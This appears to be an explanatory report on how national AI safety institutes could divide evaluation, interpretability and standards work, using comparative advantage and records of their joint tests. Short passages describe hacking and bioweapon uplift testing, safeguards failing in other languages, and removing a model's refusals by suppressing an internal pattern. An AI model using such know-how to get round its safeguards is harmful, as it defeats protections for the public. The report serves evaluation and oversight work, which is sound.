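# How national AI safety institutes should divide their research

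## What are national AI safety institutes, and what work do they share?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test or study advanced AI systems for safety or security. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and other governments soon followed. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to a group of these bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). No member has the staff to study everything that might go wrong with a new AI model, so each has to choose its work, and a sensible choice depends partly on what the others are doing.

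"AI safety institute" is still the usual general term for the members of this group, although their official names are a poor guide to who belongs. Britain's institute has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, the EU's member is an office with much wider duties, and the American centre is on its third name.

### From Bletchley to the Network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British institute to April 2023, when the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The government put around £100 million into it, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Japan followed the British and American announcements with its own institute in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese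 institutes the "first wave". All three are technical bodies inside government that focus narrowly on the safety of advanced AI, and none has regulatory powers.

The EU went about it differently. Its AI Office, which opened in early 2024, enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission later gave it the duties of a safety institute as well. A Brussels think tank doubted in 2024 that the two jobs fit together: CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* pointed out that the AI Office still had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit more than 100 days after its launch. The British institute had published its first progress report by day 81. (That comparison is two years old, and it measures the speed of hiring, which is only one of the things a government might want from such a body.)

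At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link these institutes. In the Seoul Statement, they promised "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes and said that members might coordinate research, share resources and exchange evaluations. The statement set no goals or mechanisms, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study from a Washington think tank, describes it as short on detail. Germany and Italy signed the statement and looked like future members, but in September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya would take the last remaining place. Technical experts from the ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

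A year later, in San Diego, the members changed the group's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to its present one, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a tighter focus on the science of measurement. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on about testing and the questions they had left open. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It advises independent testers on setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability.

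The institutes have agreed on methods but not on purpose. According to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST is the American government's measurement laboratory and the parent of its AI centre. The centre's mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes working for American "dominance" of international standards. Dividing research is harder among partners who each hope to set the standards than among departments of one agency.

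### The ten members

The table lists each member's contributions to the group. Most of the information on Australia, Japan, Kenya and South Korea dates from 2024, when several of these governments were still making plans.

| Member | Body | Legal role | Main work | Budget or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No institute yet in November 2024 | Undecided in 2024 | Undecided in 2024 | No figure in 2024 surveys |
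| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Research and advice | Evaluations; advice on what testers should disclose | C$50 million for 2024–2029 |
| European Union | AI Office | Regulator within the European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act; codes of practice; evaluations | €46.5 million to set up (2024) |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Research and advice | Evaluation methods and priorities | Unclear in 2024 |
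| Japan | AI Safety Institute (2024) | Part of a public IT agency; no regulatory powers | Design of evaluations; research towards standards | Unclear in 2024 |
| Kenya | No institute yet in November 2024 | Undecided in 2024 | Undecided in 2024 | No figure in 2024 surveys |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research body under the media and telecoms authority | Tests of whole AI systems; safer model design | S$50 million set-up grant (2022) |
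| South Korea | Institute announced in May 2024 | No detail in 2024 surveys | No detail in 2024 surveys | No figure in 2024 surveys |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Directorate of the science ministry; no power over companies | Tests before and after release; safety research; coordinating the Network | About eight times the American budget; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
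| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Part of NIST; works through voluntary agreements | Unclassified tests for security risks; assessments of foreign models; voluntary standards | $10 million a year (2026); about a dozen staff (2024) |

The last column cannot be used to rank all ten, because it mixes set-up grants, multi-year totals and yearly budgets. The Canadian, European and Singaporean sums come from CFG and are at least two years old. The only recent like-for-like comparison is between Britain and the United States. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The gap may well widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the British institute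 the extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. NIST has asked for $17.0 million more for AI in fiscal year 2027, only part of which would go to the American centre.

The American centre's legal basis is also weaker than its mandate suggests, because it is not established in law and depends on the administration of the day. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press found, and its officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to that office.

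Some countries have institutes but are not members of the Network. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, counted Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among them in 2026. China's status is hard to determine from outside. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues knew only of a Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of research organisations with little sign of government involvement and no website in Chinese. India is also outside the Network, though the members planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in early 2026. Araujo and colleagues described an Indian debate that gave health, education and agriculture at least as much weight as safety, and they thought an institute with those priorities might appeal to other developing countries.

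### Evaluation, interpretability and standards

The institutes do three kinds of technical work. Each kind requires different resources, so the best way to divide it among the institutes may also differ.

**Evaluation** is structured testing of what an AI system can do, tends to do or can be made to do. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

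A test like that takes computing power and skilled staff, but the testers needed no permission for the open-weight half of the comparison. Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's consent, known as pre-deployment access, which companies in Britain and the United States grant voluntarily. Britain has secured it from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, British testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed in time. Access seems to depend on reputation. Some companies told CFG's researchers in 2024 that they worked with the British institute because its work was the best, not because it started early. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model as too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only body outside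 the United States with access to judge it. The other members could not have checked that evaluation at the time, however many experts they had.

Some evaluations, such as testing whether a chatbot's advice on a pathogen would work, also require classified information. CEPA sees access to this information as the institutes' main advantage over the companies' own testers. Other evaluations require language skills. The Network's members agree, in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, that a safeguard may work differently across languages and cultures. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in Swahili, and a Kenyan team is far better placed to notice this than a British one.

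**Interpretability** is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. CSIS uses "assurance" for something close to this, namely understanding how a model makes decisions and why it behaves as it does. When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an evaluation records the refusal. An interpretability researcher examines the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it reads the request, looking for a pattern that appears with harmful requests but not harmless ones. The researcher then suppresses the pattern and runs the model again. If the refusals stop, the pattern was probably part of their cause, and there is some reason to worry about how easily an attacker could do the same.

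This work needs deeper access than most evaluations do. A tester can learn a lot by typing questions into a finished product, but the nerve-agent experiment requires reading and changing the model's internal numbers. For a closed model, only the developer can provide that access. Researchers can study open-weight models without the developer's help, but those models may differ from the one a government is worried about. The work also requires computing power and researchers, who are scarce. Classified knowledge and knowledge of a particular language usually matter much less.

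**Standards** are agreed written methods or requirements that many organisations follow. NIST has published a draft standard, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help.) If testers in several countries adopted the same practices, their findings on uplift would be easier to compare.

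Drafting a standard requires people who know from testing which methods fail, and getting it adopted requires a seat on the committee that approves it and staff who can keep attending. Standards also vary in legal weight. Araujo and colleagues distinguish light-touch procedures, such as those from Japan and the United States, from the EU's standards, which feed into regulation. They also report a complaint that the institutes may be repeating the work of older standards bodies. CSIS warned that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions would often cost companies too much.

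### More ground or more checking

CSIS hoped in 2024 that members would coordinate their roles and stop repeating one another's research, but some repetition is worth funding. The British comparison of hacking skills covered DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST reports that the American centre evaluated the same DeepSeek model in April 2026 and completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 some time after that model's release in June. Both governments paid to test the same two models, but that alone does not show whether the overlap was wasteful.

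Suppose the American and British institutes both want to know how well DeepSeek V4-Pro can break into a computer network. Under **specialisation**, each institute concentrates on some tasks and relies on others for the rest, so the Americans could run this test while the British study something else. Under **redundancy**, both agree to run the test separately, by their own methods, and compare results, so the second test may catch a mistake in the first. Under **duplication**, both run much the same test because neither asked what the other was doing, and they never compare results. An outsider would see two reports on one model under either redundancy or duplication.

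The members' February 2026 list of open questions included what testers should prioritise, given that money, people and time are limited. France's INESIA has since proposed an approach. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, testers should first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those find something. This helps a single institute plan its year, but it doesn't address what that institute should do when a partner has already run the test.

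Suppose two institutes have one team each, and a developer will release a new model in two weeks. Each team has time to examine one danger properly. If one team tests for hacking and the other for biological weapons, each danger is tested only once, and an error in either test will probably go unnoticed until after release. If both teams test for hacking, the governments will have more reliable results on hacking but none on biological weapons. Hiring more people would help, but these experts are scarce and the developer won't delay the release while the institutes recruit. The institutes therefore have to decide whether the experts they have should cover more dangers or check each other's work.

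## What does comparative advantage mean for research that everyone can use?

Institutes that decide to cover more dangers still have to agree on who covers which. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that they could concentrate on areas "where they excel or that are of particular concern to them". But if excelling is the test, an institute that is worse than another at everything has no work to do. Economists' answer to this problem is **comparative advantage**, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least other work.

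### Cloth, wine and evaluations

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo compared England with Portugal. In his example, making a certain amount of cloth takes 100 men a year in England and 90 in Portugal, and making a certain amount of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs fewer men for both, yet Ricardo argued that it should make wine and buy its cloth from England.

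The reason is what each country gives up to make each good, which economists call **opportunity cost**. The 120 Englishmen who make the wine could have made 1.2 lots of cloth instead, while the 80 Portuguese could have made only about 0.9. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth to make wine, and England gives up less wine to make cloth. If each country makes one lot of each good, the two need 390 men between them. If England makes both lots of cloth and Portugal both lots of wine, they need 360 for the same output, and each country saves some of its own labour.

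Ricardo made the same point in a footnote about two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is a fifth better than the other at making hats and a third better at making shoes. Both gain if the better man makes only shoes and the other makes the hats.

Suppose two institutes, A and B, have ten teams each. In a year, one of A's teams can complete 10 cyber evaluations (tests of a model's hacking ability) or 5 language evaluations (tests of its safeguards in a particular language). One of B's teams can complete 2 cyber evaluations or 4 language evaluations. A is better at both, but the opportunity costs differ. A gives up two cyber evaluations for every language evaluation, while B gives up half a cyber evaluation.

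| Arrangement | A's teams (cyber, language) | B's teams (cyber, language) | Cyber evaluations | Language evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even splits | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 60 | 45 |
| B does only languages; A gives them one team | 9, 1 | 0, 10 | 90 | 45 |
| Each does only one kind | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 100 | 40 |
| The wrong way round | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 20 | 50 |

The second arrangement produces 30 more cyber evaluations than the first and the same number of language evaluations. Each team that B moves from cyber to languages does 4 language evaluations instead of 2 cyber ones. A can then do 4 fewer language evaluations and use the time for 8 more cyber evaluations. The net gain is 6 cyber evaluations per team, and B moves five teams.

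B is useful here even though it is slower at everything. If A worked alone and still wanted 45 language evaluations, it would need nine teams for them and could complete only 10 cyber evaluations with the tenth. Together, A and B complete 90 cyber evaluations, all run by A.

The last row of the table shows that specialising helps only when each institute takes on the task for which it has the lower opportunity cost. Specialising would also gain nothing if B were worse than A by the same proportion at both tasks. For instance, if B's teams could complete 2 cyber evaluations or 1 language evaluation, B would give up 2 cyber evaluations for each language evaluation, just as A does.

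Ricardo also assumed that workers and money stay in their own country. He accepted that English investors, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if the English moved their capital and labour to Portugal and made everything there, but he thought people seldom did so because they distrusted foreign governments and disliked leaving home. Likewise, if B's ten teams could join A and work at A's speed, the twenty teams could complete 110 cyber evaluations and 45 language evaluations. But governments rarely pay for another country's institute, and secret work usually requires a security clearance from the country doing it. The British science ministry did plan to explore staff exchanges, according to a 2024 statement quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That paper also suggests dividing the work by subject, with one institute advancing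 research on interpretability and another on how far AI helps people acquire biological skills.

### How research differs from wine

A published finding is available to everyone, whereas a bottle of wine shipped to England is no longer available in Portugal. A and B can therefore each use all 90 cyber evaluations and all 45 language evaluations. This makes the possible gain larger than in Ricardo's trade, though much of it comes from sharing and doesn't require specialisation. With an even split and no sharing, B would have only its own 10 cyber evaluations. If both institutes published and avoided repeating each other's tests, B would have 60, and specialising would raise that to 90.

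The trouble is that findings have no price. A Portuguese merchant ships wine because an English buyer pays for it, and the payment buys cloth. B would be giving up its cyber work in the hope that A will go on doing cyber evaluations and go on publishing them. If A stopped publishing, B would be left with no cyber results at all, where an even split would have given it 10. This is a realistic worry, since the American centre has already stopped publishing. Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News. (The theory of public goods, which deals with things that people can use without paying, also predicts that A may do less of this work than everyone together would want.)

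Some useful work also loses its value if everyone can see it. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it built with the American centre to measure how far AI models help novices with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale withholds the test data because models learn the answers to widely distributed tests, and their scores then mean little. A partner government can read the scores, but it can't run the test on a new model unless someone gives it the questions privately.

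DualChem also shows how hard it is to count research. It has 600 questions, and Scale tested about 30 models on it, which could count as one evaluation or 30. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but we can't tell from the total how much work each one took. Ricardo could treat one lot of cloth as much like another, but an evaluation might take an afternoon or several months, and it might find nothing. Interpretability is even harder to count, since a team can spend a year on a method that doesn't work.

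Rough numbers may still be good enough. Suppose B's planners were too optimistic, and its teams complete 2 language evaluations a year instead of 4. Moving B to languages would still yield 10 more cyber evaluations than an even split, with the same number of language evaluations. The gain disappears only if B's rate drops to 1. When opportunity costs differ as much as they do here, planners can be quite wrong about the rates and still divide the work correctly. When the costs are close, a small mistake could lead both institutes to specialize in the wrong kind of evaluation.

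The rates also change, because people get better at what they practise. Cafe Hayek's *The Division of Labor* (2007), a post on an economics blog, contrasts Ricardo's account, in which people specialise because they already differ, with Adam Smith's, in which specialisation comes from a growing market and can start among people who are equally good at everything. If Smith's account fits the institutes better, A may be ahead on cyber evaluations mainly because its government paid for them earlier.

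Old funding decisions can shape a country's research strengths for decades. *The latent structure of global scientific development* (2021) compared countries' publications by discipline and suggested that the relative strength of Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan in applied physics was a remnant of Soviet research priorities. The origin of such a strength hardly matters for next year's plan, but it matters a great deal for a ten-year plan, because strengths can change in that time. If B's cyber teams could learn to complete 8 evaluations a year, B's opportunity costs would equal A's and the reason for dividing the work would be gone. Ricardo also allowed for such changes, writing that if the English found a much better way to make wine, the two countries might "exchange employments". However, an institute that has given up a subject gets no practice in it, so the division can persist because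 the institute may never find out how good it could have become.

Finally, each government wants some expertise of its own. If it relies on a foreign institute for all its cyber evaluations, it may have nobody at home who can explain the results to a minister or notice a mistake in them. Losing the skill matters less with a good like wine, which a country can import without knowing how to make it. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by the non-profit All Tech Is Human, describes in-house expertise as one of the main things these bodies provide. One stated aim of the American centre's agreements with developers is likewise "a clear understanding in government" of what AI can do.

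B can keep some of that knowledge without reducing output much. Suppose it leaves one team on cyber evaluations and puts nine on languages, and A makes up the missing language evaluations. The two institutes then complete 45 language evaluations and 84 cyber evaluations, compared with 90 cyber evaluations if B had no cyber team. That is a small loss for having someone at B who can read A's reports critically. Each further team B keeps on cyber means another 6 fewer evaluations, and a government that wants its own experts in every subject will end up close to an even split.

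### Where an advantage comes from

The rates in the example are given, but a real institute's rates depend on its staff, the languages they speak, its secret knowledge, its legal powers, its links to standards bodies and its access to models. It helps to consider these separately because an institute can lose some of them much faster than others.

Skilled staff help with nearly every task, but they can leave. The American centre has had several departures, including a director whom the government hired in April 2026 and fired within days, and his successor, who resigned after a few months. A government can also bring in skills from outside. For DualChem, Scale supplied the expertise in building tests, while the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its understanding of the risks. Skill at building tests may therefore be a weaker reason to specialise than it seems, at least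 for a government that can work with a company like Scale.

**Secret knowledge** is much harder to share. The American centre's agreements with developers allow it to test models in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. But an institute that relies on secrets may be unable to show its partners how it reached its conclusions, so it may be least able to share its best work.

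Knowledge of languages is the advantage smaller members are most likely to have. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Network's joint tests, Kenya analysed the results in Kiswahili and Canada those in Cantonese and Farsi. In a later test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Buying more computers can't solve this alone, because someone who speaks the language has to check the judgements.

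But speaking the language is not enough to run the test. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and co-authored the report, yet Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself. They also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Where Africans designed the work but others controlled the computers, funding or model access, the evaluators had partial independence at most. In the example, B's rate of 4 language evaluations may depend on A's equipment.

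**Legal powers** vary widely. The EU's AI Office enforces a law, whereas no British law made evaluation mandatory as of early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Institutes acquire legal powers slowly, but only lawmakers or courts can take them away.

**Links to standards bodies** are similarly durable. The American centre belongs to NIST. Shortly before the Network's first meeting in 2024, Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* reported that NIST's guidance on managing AI risks had served as a model for Japan's guidelines, and described the American and European plans for standards as the most detailed. An institute with such links can get a method adopted more easily than an outsider can, even if the outsider's method is better.

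**Access to models** differs from the other five because someone else grants it. A good reputation helps a tester get access but doesn't entitle them to it, and governments as well as companies now decide who gets it. By July 2026, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

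Britain's turn came in September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the Americans had reviewed them, according to a Politico story that Reuters relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before any partner received the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute. In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed. (Neither the administration nor the two companies had commented when Reuters ran these stories.)

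The British testers had presumably lost none of their skill between August and late September. They could still test open-weight models, or any product on sale, but their output on an unreleased model they weren't allowed to see would have been zero. An institute usually loses skill gradually, as people leave or fall out of practice, and can respond by hiring and training, but it can lose access in a day because of a decision in another country. When one institute appears five times as productive as another at testing new models, its partners should therefore find out how much of the difference would remain if both had the same access.

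### Can anyone measure it?

Ricardo knew his costs because he made them up. Economists who study real trade seldom can observe them, so they look at what countries sell. Béla Balassa proposed the usual measure in 1965. His index of **revealed comparative advantage** (RCA) compares a product's share of one country's exports with its share of the world's exports. In the form that UNCTAD's *Revealed Comparative Advantage* sets out (UNCTAD is the United Nations' trade and development body), it is:

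$$RCA_{c,i} = \frac{X_{c,i} \,/\, \sum_j X_{c,j}}{X_{w,i} \,/\, \sum_j X_{w,j}}$$

Here $X_{c,i}$ is country $c$'s exports of product $i$, and $\sum_j X_{c,j}$ is its total exports. The denominator has the same two figures for the world, $w$. If wine makes up 10% of a country's exports and 2% of the world's, the country's index for wine is 5. An index above 1 counts as a revealed advantage.

Researchers use the same ratio for science, with publications in place of exports. They call it the activity index, which *Multi-Affiliated Authors Behave Differently across Fields and Host Country Preferences* (2023) traces to a 1977 work by Frame. To apply it to the institutes, an analyst would need to count each institute's finished work in every field, in comparable units.

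With such data, the index gives the right answer for A and B as long as both split their teams evenly. Cyber evaluations are two-thirds of A's output and 57% of the combined output, so A's index for cyber is about 1.17. B's index for languages is about 1.56. But suppose B's minister was worried about hackers and put nine of B's ten teams on cyber evaluations. B would complete 18 cyber evaluations and 4 language evaluations, and its index for cyber would be about 1.17. A's index for languages would rise to about 1.11. Nobody's skill would have changed, yet an adviser who trusted the index would move B to cyber and A to languages, which is the worst arrangement in the table.

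Trade data have a milder form of this problem. UNCTAD warns that the index ignores subsidies and tariffs, and Leromain and Orefice (2013), in *New Revealed Comparative Advantage Index*, object that it mixes everything that influences trade. Still, an exporter with high costs tends to lose customers, so sales partly reflect costs. Institutes have no customers to lose, so their output mostly reflects where a government chose to put its staff.

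Balassa used the revealed comparative advantage (RCA) index more cautiously than many later users have. According to *顕示的比較優位（RCA）指数の考え方と適切な利用法*, a Japanese guide to using the index properly, he mainly used it to rank the industries within a country and then compared those rankings between countries. He didn't read much into any single value.

Counting publications would make matters worse. The American centre would score nothing for any period in which it published nothing, however many models it had tested. Classified work would never be counted. Kenya would get credit for running an evaluation that, as far as the records show, others ran. One remedy is to give more weight to influential papers, as *A new bibliometric approach to assess the scientific specialization of regions* (2018) does. Another is to measure how much knowledge flows from one country to others, as *The balance of knowledge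 flows* (2019) does. This would suit institutes better because it could give Britain credit for Inspect, the free testing software that other countries can use. But neither remedy can count work that an institute keeps private, and neither measures what the work cost.

The simplest and most useful figure is the number of weeks a team spends on each kind of evaluation. Two institutes could agree on a few cyber and language tests, run all of them separately, and record how long each test took them and what mistakes they made. They would duplicate each other's work for about a month, but they would end up with a fair estimate of their opportunity costs, which they can't get by counting past publications.

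## How is the work divided now?

The institutes do not seem to have run a trial like that, and they have no published plan for who should study what. The best evidence of how they divide the work is what each did in their three joint tests of models.

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks). NIST described this as a proof of concept. The test was meant to get the members discussing how each tests models, so the scores mattered little.

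The members ran a larger joint exercise in February 2025. Britain led a set of hacking tests, while Singapore, with Japan as co-lead, tested whether safeguards hold up in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine languages. Singapore ran the prompts through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and sent the answers to its partners. Each institute then judged the answers in one to three languages, following a guide Singapore wrote.

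In July 2025 members of the Network tested AI agents together. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the hacking tests again. The United States took no part, although the testers used an American version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The Network had published no further joint tests by October 2026, so this evidence is more than a year old.

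### Designing a test and running it

Adan and colleagues coded what each of the ten members did in each of these three exercises. This produced 29 records rather than 30, because the Americans missed the last exercise. The researchers looked for two kinds of authority in each record.

Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. In July 2025, for example, Kenya had some design authority but, as far as the records show, no infrastructure authority. Its staff wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks, along with simulated tools for the agents to use. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform, Moonshot, under its own scoring rules.

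Even Kenya had only partial authority over the design, because it supplied content for a framework that Singapore had set. Whoever sets the framework decides what counts as harm and how to measure it. An institute that supplies content for another's framework has a say in this year's test, but it may be unable to repeat the test when next year's model comes out.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Exercises in which it ran models |
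|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | 3 |
| Australia | Not recorded | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models | 2 |
| United States | Led and ran models | Helped with analysis | Did not take part | 1 |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led and ran models | Translated and judged answers | 1 |
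| France | Not recorded | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models | 1 |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Translated and judged answers | Designed new parts and ran models | 1 |
| European Union | Not recorded | Helped with analysis | Ran models | 1 |
| Canada | Not recorded | Translated and judged answers | Translated and judged answers | 0 |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Judged answers | Designed new parts | 0 |

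Singapore and Britain led all three exercises and ran models in each. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of them. The EU's AI Office is the only member that ran models without designing any part of a test. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the office was one of three members that ran the July 2025 hacking tests.

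The roles in the middle of the table were not stable. Four institutes ran models in February 2025 and six in July. France, South Korea and the EU joined in, while Japan went back to translating and judging answers. Japan had earlier helped to lead the language tests and run some of them, so it presumably still could. Its staff may have been busy, or may have seen no point in running tests that six others were running. A zero in the last column is therefore weak evidence that an institute cannot run models.

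Adan and colleagues also caution that the documents can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had to accept them. Canada may have specialised by agreement. National income doesn't explain the pattern, since Canada is rich and did much the same jobs as Kenya. Some roles may also have gone unreported, because the reports probably describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The November 2024 report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are blank.

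Summaries of joint tests can leave out contributors. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* credits the United States and Singapore with input and analysis for the February 2025 hacking tests. The same passage in Japan AISI's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes Joint Testing Exercise* also credits Australia and the European Commission.

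Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya faces a "control gap" in the Network that more resources on the same terms would not close. They found no documented right for Kenya to rerun or reuse the July 2025 tests, and they want each participant to have its own access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test. That is reasonable for closed models, but it seems less necessary for the February 2025 language tests, because anyone could download the two models and Singapore published the prompts and scoring measures on Moonshot, which is free to use. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but public records show no dedicated computing power. For tests like these, a modest amount of computing power would give it most of the control it lacks.

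The joint tests mostly used open-weight models, which every member could obtain. We can therefore learn little from them about how the institutes would divide the testing of a closed model that only one or two of them are allowed to access.

### One question each

The members divided up some writing in 2026. By July, three institutes had each published an answer to a different question from the members' February list of open questions. The AI Security Institute summarised all three answers after the Seoul meeting.

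Singapore studied how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's records, instructions and filters, and a fault may lie in any of them. Singapore recommends identifying the system's particular risks, building a realistic test setting, and measuring how the system reached a result as well as the result itself. It also recommends scoring with a mix of fixed rules, AI judges and people.

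Canada asked what evaluators should disclose about their work. It wants them to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but to withhold details that would help an attacker or let a developer train a model on the answers. Such details include test questions about chemical weapons and successful ways of getting round a safeguard. France gave the third answer, advising evaluators to begin with the decision a test will inform.

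This is the clearest division of labour in the Network's record. It was easy to make because writing about method takes little computing power and no access to unreleased models, and a member that dislikes France's answer can write another. The work also needs less checking than a test does, since readers in Tokyo can judge Canada's argument by reading it but would have to see the data or rerun the test to judge a Canadian test result.

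If institutes divide evaluations among themselves and one follows Canada's approach, its partners will learn how a dangerous-capability test worked but won't receive the questions. They will have to trust the result or build their own test, unless the institutes arrange to exchange the sensitive parts privately.

### How much of the testing overlaps?

Several models have had more than one government tester, but the overlap has taken very different forms.

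| Model | Institutes | Did they run the same test? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B (2024) | United States, Britain, Singapore | Unclear: three benchmarks among three institutes |
| OpenAI's o1 and some Anthropic models | Britain, United States | Unclear, but they worked jointly |
| Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (2025) | Singapore; Australia and Japan in one language each | Yes, with slightly different computing set-ups |
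| Two unnamed open-weight models (2025) | Britain, European Union, Australia | Yes at first, then each varied different settings |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 (2026) | Britain, United States | Unclear, and no sign of a joint plan |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Britain; perhaps the United States | Unknown: only Britain has published a test |

In 2025, Australia deliberately repeated the Mandarin part of Singapore's tests, and Japan repeated the Japanese part, to find out whether the computing set-up affected the answers.

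In the July 2025 hacking tests, the institutes duplicated some work and divided the rest. Britain, the EU and Australia first ran the same baseline of 119 challenges, with ten attempts at each and the same limits on the agent. Each then changed different settings, such as the randomness of the model's output, the amount of text it could process or the tools it could use. The common baseline made the later results comparable, and dividing the variations let the three institutes try more of them. Kenya, Canada and South Korea then helped to analyse the results. The institutes specialised on a small scale by splitting this analysis, which Seah and colleagues say they did "for efficient division of resources".

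There is much less evidence about testing outside the joint exercises. Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 and some of Anthropic's models jointly before release, according to hey.paris, an Australian blog. The tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are the most likely cases of duplication, because each government seems to have tested these models for its own purposes. But the British wanted to know how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which takes a consistent series of tests on many models. An American test of one Chinese model would not have given them a comparable result unless it used the same tasks.

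Claude Mythos Preview shows how much harder the question becomes when a model is closed. Britain's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026. The institute used its own set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. The testers also had it attack two simulated networks. It took over a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, but failed to complete the other network, which imitated industrial equipment.

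No other institute seems to have published a test of the model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that American agencies also had access to it, and the American centre's pre-release tests concentrate on hacking, biological and chemical risks, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. So the Americans may well have tested Mythos Preview for hacking. They could have run Britain's test only if Britain had given them its challenges and simulated networks. If they used their own, the two governments would have independent evidence on the same question, which would be valuable if they compared it in private. Public sources don't establish whether they did.

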